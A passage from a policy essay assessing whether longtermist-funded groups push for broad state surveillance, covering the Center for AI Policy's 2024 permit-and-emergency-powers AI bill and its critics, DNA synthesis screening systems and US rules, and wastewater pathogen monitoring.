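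Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a categorical ban on open models and wants mandatory safety tests for every "sufficiently capable" model, open or closed. The same test would be harder for developers of open models to pass. A company that runs a closed model can add a filter or cut off a dangerous user after release, and can rely on those measures to pass the test. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove such protections, so its developer has to show that the model would be safe without them.

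## A model bill with permits and emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy wrote the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as model legislation, a complete statute that any member of Congress could introduce in whole or in part. Unlike SB 1047, it would have required companies to get a government permit before training an advanced model, and it would have let officials halt the whole industry in an emergency. The bill is the best example in American domestic policy for critics who fear that AI safety groups want sweeping state power. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called it "shocking in its authoritarianism" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*.

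In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe justified the bill by arguing that private companies lack the incentives to deal with catastrophic risk, so the government must monitor the most capable systems and be ready to step in quickly. Some of the bill's ideas came from outside longtermist circles, though the Center chose to turn them into a draft statute. The Center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) ties the bill to part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the State Department had paid to study AI's national security risks.

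### Tiers and permits

The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and shares the Center's fear that advanced systems could be catastrophic, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. He notes that the agency's senior officials could not own AI shares or have worked at a frontier lab within the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving the agency. Those rules would make it harder for AI companies to capture their regulator.

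The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- **Low concern.** The final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer has no duties.
- **Medium concern.** The run used at least 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer registers its plans before training and tests the model every month. If the model scores 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report it.
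- **High concern.** The model has an ability that could pose a major security risk, or it is at or very near the frontier of AI development. The developer needs permits.
- **Extremely high concern.** The agency would define this tier within 12 months and set the conditions for releasing such systems within 30.

The 10²⁴ threshold is one-hundredth of the one in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size on H100 chips costs about $1.4 million. The hypothetical university laboratory would stay below the threshold, but the start-up with 4,000 rented chips would pass it in just over a week. The definition of high concern also includes any model near the frontier, so the leading developers would always need permits, however harmless their latest model turned out to be.

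A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights, and deployment. Each permit would cover one cluster, one model, one set of weights or one group of users, and a substantial change would require a new application. Three officials chosen at random would decide each case within 60 days, with help from technical evaluators. A company could appeal to a board and then to the courts. If a company had to apply for the four permits in turn, the reviews could take eight months. Mowshowitz points out that the drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet its deadline.

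For the top tier, the agency would consider whether the developer had proved mathematically that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably do what its makers intended. It would also consider whether the system was inherently unable to help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thinks no system dangerous enough to belong in this tier could pass with present methods. If he is right, Congress would be voting for a ban and letting the agency decide later what it covered.

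The bill would also set up a registry of high-performance AI chips. Chilson quotes a provision that makes it a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without filing the required form. This could apply to a student who bought a single used chip, whereas a registry of large clusters would mainly affect companies. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to specify which chips counted, and the administrator could later change the definition by regulation.

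Under the bill, a developer who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, or who knowingly lied on an application, could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a lesser crime, with a sentence of six months to a year. Oddly, as Mowshowitz points out, a developer who never applied would risk less than one who applied and defied a refusal. Developers would also have to pay for harm their models caused, even if nobody could have foreseen what a model would do.

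### How much officials could decide

Under the bill, officials would score each permit application and decide what score was good enough, so no fixed list of requirements would guarantee a permit. Some of the criteria are concrete, such as protection against theft, insurance and a maximum budget of computing power. Others depend on judgment, including the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans.

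Mowshowitz is uneasy about this part of the bill, although he supports most of its aims. He writes that judging reputation could deny Elon Musk a permit, or shut out newcomers in general. He also sees why the drafters wanted discretion. If anyone who meets the written rules can demand a permit, a reckless company can follow the rules while ignoring their purpose, so they would have to be much stricter for everybody. He would accept some discretion but wants more hard requirements and fewer points.

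His position is hard to classify as for or against the bill. He thinks it gives companies too many chances to appeal, because he considers approving a dangerous model a worse mistake than refusing a safe one. A civil libertarian would rank those mistakes the other way round. Both could still agree that applicants should be able to find out beforehand what they must do.

The same problem could decide a constitutional challenge. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Under the tests that Mark and Scher describe, the deadline and the right to go to court favor the bill, but a score that depends partly on reputation is far from a clear standard. Duffield was too certain, because courts might not treat training a model as speech. A challenge to the permit for releasing open weights would be more likely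 to succeed.

The section on rulemaking is more worrying than the permits because it weakens outside control of the agency. Chilson says the bill would exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress time to overturn major new rules before they take effect. The text Mowshowitz reproduces is milder. The administrator could skip the waiting period if delay would leave a major security risk uncontained, but Congress could still vote the rule down. The president can already skip the wait in an emergency, and the bill would extend that power to the administrator.

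Chilson's objection to another clause is stronger. When Congress rejects a rule, an agency normally can't issue one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a rule would count as different if the agency changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the agency could reissue it with a threshold of 8 × 10²⁴. Mowshowitz thinks Chilson has "a strong point" here and would delete the clause.

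Courts would have less control too. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring criterion, a judge could overturn the change only on clear and convincing evidence that the agency had exceeded its authority or that undoing the change would pose no major security risk. A company would then have to prove that something was safe, which is very hard for a new technology. Chilson adds that the administrator could easily tighten rules but would struggle to loosen them. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the under secretary may only raise the thresholds, which loosens the rules.

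Another clause asks judges who find a provision unconstitutional to rewrite it so that it reduces security risks as far as the Constitution permits. One critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. That reading is unfair, because the clause tells judges to stay within the Constitution. Mowshowitz defends the clause as a request to preserve what Congress intended. But American judges generally leave the writing of statutes to legislators, so they would probably decline to rewrite the provision.

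Finally, the agency would fund itself from the fees and fines it imposed. Chilson objects that this would give it a reason to impose more of them and would weaken Congress's control of its budget. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's work, but a regulator that also keeps its fines has a stronger incentive to impose more.

### What the government could do in an emergency

The Center's bill would let two officials order the kind of shutdown that Muehlhauser had suggested a year earlier. The president could declare an emergency because of a risk to national security from AI. The declaration would last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could:

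- suspend permits and stop any activity related to frontier AI;
- require safety precautions;
- seize model weights and restrict access to hardware;
- impose a general moratorium;
- take any other action, consistent with the rest of the act, that the administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk".

According to Reason's article, the administrator could destroy hardware and software as well as seize them, post guards to remove people from a building, and take "full possession and control of specified locations or equipment". FBI agents and federal marshals would have to help. The administrator could also shut down the frontier AI industry for a limited time without a presidential declaration. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would face the 10-to-25-year sentence.

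These powers go much further than those in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the model that poses the danger. Under the Center's bill, the government could close every frontier developer because of a danger that one of them created.

Mowshowitz says he dislikes states of emergency. He defends the powers because he can't think of a better way to stop a dangerous system that is already running, and he doesn't think a president facing one should have to wait for Congress to pass a law. He names periodic elections as the democratic control. Elections are a weak protection for the people affected, since voting out a president who acted rashly wouldn't restore a data center that guards had destroyed. Federal law normally lets a company challenge an agency's order in court, but judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and a lawsuit can easily outlast a two-month shutdown.

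### The exchange between Chilson and Green-Lowe

In July 2024, the Center's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied to Chilson in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, calling the critique "deeply misleading" and disputing its claims about weather models, open-source software and the length of the administrator's emergency powers.

Chilson had written that the agency would govern a wide range of systems, "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied that the bill "explicitly exempts" weather models. But the bill lists weather forecasting among the uses that qualify for a fast-track application, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and several others. Developers of these systems would not be exempt, because they would still have to fill in a form, though it would be less than two pages long.

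Most weather models would not need even the form, because they take too little compute to train. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, one of the best weather models of that period, on 32 chips for about four weeks. That comes to at most 2 × 10²² FLOP, far below the medium tier. Green-Lowe was therefore roughly right about the bill's effect but wrong about its wording. Chilson made a short form for unusually large models sound like control of weather forecasting.

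The argument over open-source software is more serious. Chilson claimed that open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity and make sure that each user had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false and replied that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point concerns identity checks.

The bill contains a narrower version of what Chilson described. Officials deciding whether a developer could hold the weights of a high-concern model would consider how well the developer knew its customers' real identities, as one factor in a score. Small projects would never reach the stage where this applied. Another clause requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic decisions.

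However, Chilson was nearly right about the most capable open models. Mowshowitz calculates that a developer who published the weights would fail five of the eight original criteria for a deployment permit, mostly because nobody can control downloaded copies. He concludes that officials who applied the criteria honestly would have to refuse the permit, despite the clause on fairness, and he approves. The Center could also have defended that result openly, but its director wrote about fees instead.

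Chilson said the administrator could shut down the industry for six months in an emergency without the president. Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved. Neither quoted the clause, and they may both be right if an order could run for up to six months but would expire after two without the president's approval. On that reading, Chilson left out an important limit. Even by Green-Lowe's account, an unelected official could close an industry for two months, and the president who appointed that official would then decide whether to continue.

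### Existing emergency laws

Chilson also said, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that he had never read a more authoritarian piece of technology legislation. American law already contains some comparable powers:

| Law | Who can act | What they can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's bill, 2024 | The administrator for a short time, or the president | Halt frontier AI; seize or destroy equipment and weights | The president must approve after two months, by Green-Lowe's account; Congress must approve after a year |
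| Communications Act, as amended in wartime | The president, after proclaiming a war or threat of war | Close communications facilities and remove their equipment | Powers end six months after the war or threat |
| Atomic Energy Act | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after Congress declares a war or national emergency | Suspend licenses, take back nuclear material, run power plants | Congress acts first; owners receive compensation |
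| Clean Air Act | The head of the Environmental Protection Agency | Order a polluter to stop | 60 days, unless the agency goes to court |
| Rhode Island's radiation control law | A state administrator | Order any action needed to meet the emergency | The recipient can have a hearing within 15 days |

The Center's bill is hard to call unprecedented. Under the Communications Act, a president who proclaimed a threat of war could shut down much of the country's communications network, on which far more people depend than on frontier AI. The bill's time limit is also stricter than the ordinary rule, because an AI emergency would end after a year unless Congress agreed to continue it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency every year without a vote in Congress, and the one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lasted more than 45 years.

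In other respects the existing laws are better designed than the Center's bill. The Clean Air Act has almost the same time limit as the one Green-Lowe describes, but the agency must ask a judge for more time. The Center's administrator would need only the president's approval, so the executive branch would be checking itself. The nuclear law requires Congress to act before the regulator can take anything, and owners then receive payment for the damage. Rhode Island's statute is as open-ended as anything in the Center's bill, and its orders take effect at once, but a person who receives one can quickly get a hearing before the state's director of health.

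Open-ended wording can make a law vulnerable in court. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan relied on a 1945 law that let her issue whatever emergency orders were "reasonable" and "necessary". The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, recounts that the state's supreme court struck the law down in October 2020 because those two words did not meaningfully constrain her. The last of the model bill's listed powers is somewhat tighter, since it requires an imminent risk and an action that fits the rest of the act. Federal courts are also much less likely to strike down a law on this ground. Even so, the administrator would judge what was necessary. The drafters could have limited the clause to particular systems and required written findings, as Obernolte and Trahan later did.

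### What became of the bill

Green-Lowe said his staff had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the proposal before announcing it, so the Center was asking for a law, not just exploring an idea. No member of Congress had sponsored it by mid-2024, when Chilson wrote his article.

In April 2025 the group published a narrower version, the Responsible AI Act. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempted narrow systems and any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. Even the hypothetical frontier company would be exempt if its $648 million run were its only one. Private auditors would judge a developer's safeguards, and a federal office would review their findings before issuing a permit to deploy the model. The bill kept the emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties.

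| Question | 2024 bill | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Developers above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone who acquires or transfers a covered chip | Developers that spend at least $1 billion on training, and AI data centers |
| What is collected | Training plans, test results, chip transfers, some customers' identities | Audits of safeguards, and data centers' checks on their customers |
| What triggers it | The size of a training run, a model's abilities or a chip transfer; an emergency | Spending on a general-purpose model; an emergency |
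| What officials can forbid or seize | Training, possession or release of a model; in an emergency, all frontier AI work | Release of a model; further powers in an emergency |
| Who reviews it, and when it ends | A board and the courts for permits; the president and Congress for emergencies | A federal office checks the auditors' findings; set procedures for emergencies |

Neither version would put the general public under surveillance, though the 2024 chip registry could hold the names of private individuals, so the bill gives little support to Torres's prediction. The 2024 version strongly supports the libertarian prediction, because it combined permits, emergency powers and a near-ban on the most capable open models with limits on the power of Congress and the courts over the agency's rules. A company that had broken no rule would still lose an ordinary liberty if the government seized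 its equipment under an industry-wide order.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* describes the Center's second bill, from 2025, as "relatively ambitious" for Congress but close to the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The Center was still willing to let legislators split the bill up or take only a small part of it.

The Center for AI Policy has since run out of money and stopped most of its work. It says on its website that most of its funding came from individual donors, whom it does not name, and that several of them made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It also received seed money through an organization that Jaan Tallinn sponsored. Tallinn's support links the bill to longtermist funding, but the anonymous donors may have had other motives. The Center does not list Coefficient Giving among its backers.

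Chilson wrote that AI doomers had hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists behind them. Very little of that money can have gone to the Center, which wrote this bill. The largest longtermist funders had ample money to keep the Center open but let it close. That makes it hard to present the 2024 bill as the program of the whole movement. It doesn't prove that the funders rejected permits or emergency powers, because they may have disliked the Center's staff or prospects more than its ideas.

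## Screening DNA orders and watching for new pathogens

If longtermists want to watch everybody, their biotechnology proposals are the most likely place to find evidence of it. Training a frontier AI model takes a data center, but biotechnology might one day let a single person cause a catastrophe, so the culprit could be anyone, as Torres's prediction assumes. Bostrom suggested checking the customers of DNA suppliers and confining synthesis to a few monitored firms. American policy has moved toward the first measure but has not adopted the second, so people can still buy their own synthesis machines.

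### How a supplier checks an order

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A researcher who needs a gene enters its sequence on a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories make their own with a benchtop synthesizer. Scientists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but in 2002 a team used it to assemble an infectious virus for the first time. The DNA cost more than $10 a letter then. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

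A supplier that screens its orders goes through these steps:

1. Software cuts the ordered sequence into short overlapping stretches and compares each one with a database of "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous germs or toxins.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether that person has a legitimate use for the material.
3. If the software finds a match, an employee with training in biology works out what it means. The employee may call the customer, or the biosafety officer who oversees hazardous work at the customer's institution.
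4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, and reports an order it can't explain to the authorities.
5. It keeps a record, so that investigators could later trace where a piece of DNA came from.

The length of the stretches affects customers as well as security, because shorter stretches more often match harmless DNA by chance. Asimov Press notes that software can't simply flag every resemblance, since dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G* describes 30 to 50 letters as a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

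Much of the industry has screened voluntarily for years. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group, monitor about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis. Employing people to investigate flagged orders is expensive, which gives low-cost suppliers an incentive to skip screening.

### The Common Mechanism and SecureDNA

Longtermist donors have paid for two free screening tools. One of them, the Common Mechanism, belongs to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a foundation in Geneva, which launched it in May 2024, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis*. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) describes the tool's design and acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, the Peterson Foundation, and Effective Giving, a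 Dutch organization that advises large donors. The tool flags matches of 50 letters or more. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, says it runs on the supplier's own computers and sends no data to IBBIS.

SecureDNA, the system that Baum and colleagues describe, checks orders of 30 letters or more. Open Philanthropy and Effective Giving also supported it, along with an anonymous philanthropist in mainland China. The designers took no government money, to stay neutral between countries. The hard part was comparing an order with the list of hazards without showing either to the other side, since a company's DNA order may be a valuable trade secret and a complete list of hazards could be dangerous in the wrong hands. That is a cryptographic problem, so the designers include Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method.

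In outline, it works like this:

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into stretches of 30 or 42 letters, and also translates it into short pieces of protein. It turns each piece into a number, *x*.
2. It picks a random secret number, *b*, and sends *x*ᵇ to a group of key servers. They can't recover *x*, because the system uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backward from a power.
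3. The key servers apply their own secret, *k*, and return *x*ᵇᵏ.
4. The supplier's software removes *b*, which leaves *x*ᵏ, and sends that code to a database.
5. The database holds codes for known hazards, made with the same *k*. Two identical codes mean that the order contains a hazardous piece.

No single server holds *k*. The designers split it into shares, for example across five servers, any three of which can work together to use it. They replace the shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into several servers between two replacements. The database operator learns the length of an order and may notice that two orders have a piece in common. If there is a match, the operator also learns which hazard the order matched. The operator never sees the rest of the sequence.

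Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totaling 67 million letters, that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. About 96 percent matched no hazard, and SecureDNA would have refused 0.41 percent. The researchers found no random false alarms, because every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched.

The suppliers had filled these orders, presumably for legitimate laboratories that study or fight disease, so this impressive result doesn't mean that one customer in 240 was dangerous. Almost everyone whom good screening software stops will be a scientist doing an ordinary job, so the system's fairness depends heavily on how quickly the scientist can get the order released. The designers estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be refused.

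To avoid the delay, they propose an "exemption token", a digital certificate signed by a biosafety officer that lists the hazardous material a laboratory may handle. The laboratory's members can then order that material without waiting. Each order triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department.

The computing needed for screening costs very little. A prototype that could check 10 billion letters of DNA a year needed servers costing about $8,000 a year. Its designers thought a one-time purchase of $50,000 in central hardware could screen the world's orders for five years. Neither figure includes wages for the people who review flagged orders.

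One suggestion in Baum and colleagues' paper deserves more scrutiny than the rest. Suppliers could store the codes from past orders while trusted parties hold the old keys. After a catastrophe, the trusted parties would release the keys so that investigators could search years of orders for a hazard nobody had known about. Like Bostrom's turnkey system, this would create a power to search that stays unused until somebody decides to use it. It would cover only DNA orders, but a law adopting it would have to define a catastrophe and specify who decides that one has happened.

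### One order for a bird flu gene

Suppose a federally funded university team developing a poultry vaccine orders a 1,500-letter gene from a dangerous strain of bird flu. Its supplier uses SecureDNA, a system the federal government has approved under the policy that takes full effect in October 2027.

The software cuts the order into 1,471 overlapping stretches of 30 letters and 1,459 of 42. At the prototype's speed this takes a little over a second on one processor core, and the order's share of the server cost is about a tenth of a cent. Several stretches match the bird flu entry. If the biosafety officer has already approved the work, the team attaches its token and the order goes through. Otherwise the supplier's employee contacts the university, and the team may wait for days. If nobody at the university can vouch for the work, the supplier refuses and reports the order.

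When a student orders a jellyfish gene that makes cells glow, the sequence matches nothing the supplier screens for, so no employee reviews the order. The supplier still verifies the student's identity, and it must keep any screening record dated November 2027 until at least November 2035.

### American rules and what the campaigners asked for

The US government first published guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, and revised it in 2023. President Biden's 2023 order on AI then led the White House science office (OSTP) to publish its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Under the framework, anyone with federal money for life-science research had to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from suppliers that screened. Suppliers certified their own compliance. *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for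 Health Security, explains that suppliers had to check every stretch of 200 letters but could use any software.

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward as uncertain. Groups that wanted more screening treated the order as an opportunity. In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged the White House to support a law covering more than federally funded research, and to have Congress write the funding conditions into statute.

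The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives a detailed account of it. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an older security organization whose biology program has received Open Philanthropy grants. The main changes are these:

- Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy only from suppliers on an official list.
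- Those suppliers must check every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them.
- A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
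- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution.

Reporting should concern a civil libertarian most. According to NTI, the organizations that run the screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they can't resolve. If "flagged" includes every match, the FBI would receive the names or orders of many scientists nobody suspects of anything. In SecureDNA's test, suppliers would have received an alert or a refusal for nearly one gene in 100. NIST hasn't yet written the reporting procedures and could prevent such reports by exempting orders that a biosafety officer has approved in advance.

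The policy also sets a minimum period for keeping records, and the published summaries list no maximum. American banks generally have to keep comparable records for five years.

Longtermist-funded bodies mostly complain that the policy covers too few people. It doesn't apply to private companies or hobbyists who take no federal money. NTI wants Congress to apply screening to every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, welcomed the policy but hopes companies will screen all their customers. He helped design SecureDNA and co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic threats. His comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*.

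Congress already has a bill that would do this, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). Tom Cotton, the Republican who also introduced the Chip Security Act, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wrote it. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers to people in the United States. Suppliers would have to screen orders and customers, and would face audits and surprise tests. A court could stop a violation and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company.

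The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), a longtime Open Philanthropy grantee, praised the bill for setting standards that many leading biotech firms already follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it. On June 3, 2026, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. It would have NIST test whether screening software recognizes hazardous sequences designed by AI.

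These are requests for government policy, and many other organizations support them. The conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) published an argument for universal screening, and major DNA suppliers support a law covering the whole American market. Self-interest may explain some of the industry's support. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says that companies meeting the standard would gain an advantage over those that don't. Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins center, lists industry capture of the regulator as one risk. Free screening software makes it harder for large suppliers to use screening costs against small ones, but it doesn't reduce the cost of staff.

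Other governments are also promoting screening. In October 2024 Britain asked suppliers to screen customers and sequences, but its guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require checks on synthetic DNA and its buyers across the European Union. The act needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins expects the American rules to spread screening abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

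### What sewage and nasal swabs can reveal

Screening may prevent some outbreaks, but it can't stop a natural one. Health agencies also look for germs that are already spreading, which they call surveillance. Infected people shed genetic material from the germ, and some of it ends up in the sewers. Since 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected wastewater test results from across the country, mostly for a short list of known viruses.

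SecureBio, with Open Philanthropy's support, works on a broader method. Its researchers sequence whatever genetic material a sample contains and look for anything that is growing quickly or shows signs of engineering, including viruses nobody has seen before. These are hard to detect in sewage because almost all the genetic material there comes from other sources, mainly harmless bacteria. If a new virus accounted for one fragment in 10 million, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to expect 100 from the virus.

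A sewage sample from a treatment plant that serves half a million people can show that a virus has arrived and whether it is becoming more common, but not who has it. That privacy depends on many people's sewage being mixed together, and it weakens as officials sample closer to people's homes. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in sewage from a single dormitory, tested the 311 people who lived and worked there, and found two who were infected without symptoms. Few people would object to that in a pandemic, but the university had used sewage to decide whom to test.

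Airport programs collect more information about each person. The CDC asks arriving international travelers to volunteer a nasal swab and answer a few questions, including where they have been. Laboratories usually test the swabs in batches. The program also samples waste from aircraft toilets, which does not require passengers' consent. In August 2023 the program found a new coronavirus variant in a traveler from Japan. Health officials knew the country because the traveler had told them. A sewage sample could not have linked the virus to a person's journey.

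Public health surveillance of individuals is much older than longtermism. Doctors in the United States must report patients with tuberculosis and many other diseases to health departments, usually by name, and officials may then trace the people those patients have met. Sampling sewage is less intrusive, so people who worry about privacy have reason to prefer it where it gives the same warning.

Sewage monitoring routinely covers a whole population, without suspicion of anyone. It still falls short of mass surveillance because a virus count doesn't reveal anything about people's conduct, though a drug test on the same sample would. Police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan have used drug residues in sewage to help track down a drug manufacturer. Sewage also contains human DNA, which would be very hard to trace to individuals in a city's mixed waste but much easier in the waste from one house.

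American law may offer little protection against police use of sewage samples. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that police need no warrant to search garbage left at the curb, and a court might treat sewage the same way. A legislature that funds pathogen monitoring could provide that protection by forbidding police use, setting a minimum number of people per sample and requiring laboratories to discard human genetic sequences.

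Sewage monitoring has support well outside longtermist circles. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to a permanent biological monitoring system, including how to finance and govern it. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser.

### Customers, hobbyists and AI tools

The five questions give these answers:

| Question | US policy of November 2026 | S. 3741, not yet law | Sewage and traveler sampling |
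|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | DNA suppliers and their federally funded customers | Suppliers and anyone in the United States who buys from them | Communities as groups, and travelers who volunteer |
| What is collected | Customers' identities, flagged orders and screening records | Customers' identities and details of suspicious orders | Germs' genetic material, some human DNA, and travelers' answers |
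| What triggers it | An order of 50 letters or more; a match leads to a closer look | An order or the sale of a machine, with details left to regulation | Nothing, since sampling is routine |
| What officials can forbid or seize | Purchases from unlisted suppliers, and unauthorized jobs on a synthesizer; they can also withdraw funding | Sales that break the screening rules, with damages set by a court | Nothing directly, though a finding may lead to other measures |
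| Who reviews it, and when it ends | A review at least every four years; no end date | Courts for suppliers, and new rules at least every two years; no end date | Health agencies; no common end date |

DNA screening resembles bank reporting more closely than any of the AI measures do. Sellers identify every customer within its scope and look harder at a few, and most people never buy synthetic DNA. Even in this field, where the feared culprit could be anyone, longtermist-funded bodies have asked for checks at the point of sale, not cameras in laboratories. That counts strongly against Torres's prediction. The rule for benchtop machines comes closest to being an exception, because software has to approve each job a scientist runs in their own laboratory. Baum and colleagues compare it to printers that block the copying of banknotes. The comparison is partly fair, but unlike those printers,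 the machines rely on a database that somebody else can change.

Small laboratories and amateur biologists have more reason to complain than large institutions. A university's biosafety officer and purchasing department can vouch for its staff, but a hobbyist in a community laboratory may have only a home address to give. S. 3741 would allow faster review for institutions with a good record, so everyone else would wait longer than those institutions. It would also exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks, so the law might not affect a hobbyist who wants to make yeast glow. For those who want riskier material, Baum and colleagues point to companies that sell biosafety reviews to people without an institution, but hobbyists would have to pay for these themselves.

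Some funders do treat easy access as a goal. Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological catastrophes, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that DNA will still be cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). However, Esvelt expects the new policy to give biosafety officers much more work. If universities don't hire more of them, legitimate customers will face delays.

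Customer checks could also produce lists of suspects, though neither the policy nor the bill creates a public blacklist. S. 3741 would have suppliers send information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, run by the Commerce Department or an outside organization, to find patterns across companies. The bill requires a method that preserves privacy and exempts customers' information from public-records requests. Those provisions keep a scientist's name from competitors and journalists, but they don't entitle the scientist to an explanation for a refused order or a way to correct a mistake, and they don't limit how long the shared system may keep the data. A supplier that breaks the rules gets a grace period and a chance to defend itself in court, while a customer whom several suppliers turn away gets neither. Congress could fix this by requiring reasons for refusals and a prompt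 appeal, which should cost little because refusals should be rare.

Secrecy makes screening errors harder to challenge. Every hazard in SecureDNA's database was public when its designers published their test, but they built the system so that scientists could add entries that nobody else could read. Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers' disclosures to leave attackers unsure how each supplier screens orders. Both have good security reasons, but a customer can't dispute a secret entry, so someone independent would have to be able to check it.

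Extending the controls to AI tools for biology would be a larger step. Some of these tools design proteins that may not resemble anything in a hazard database. NTI proposes testing screening software against AI-designed sequences, which would improve the existing check without monitoring anyone's computer. Baum and colleagues go further and suggest that developers control access to protein-design tools and log hazardous designs. A developer would have to examine every design to know which ones to log. Researchers could reasonably see that as surveillance of their thinking, since a design, unlike a DNA order, isn't a request for a physical object. The suggestion comes from a research paper and isn't in S. 3741. If a bill did include it, the privacy method that SecureDNA uses for orders might reduce the intrusion, provided that it worked on designs and kept everything but the matches unreadable.

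Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and points out that some dangerous pathogens don't depend on made-to-order DNA. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. Those measures require the government to know much less about what people buy.

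## Resilience planning and government preparedness

Resilience proposals try to limit the damage from a disaster whatever its cause, and most of them involve spending money and testing plans. A government can stockpile masks or grain without knowing who might start a pandemic or a war, so these proposals offer an alternative to policing everybody who might cause harm. But some of the plans depend on harsh powers once a disaster has begun.

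### Audits of the British government

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) sets out a program for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Few policy documents have closer ties to longtermism. Toby Ord was a lead author, and the contributors included Haydn Belfield, who had replied to Torres, and Markus Anderljung, who later argued for licensing AI.

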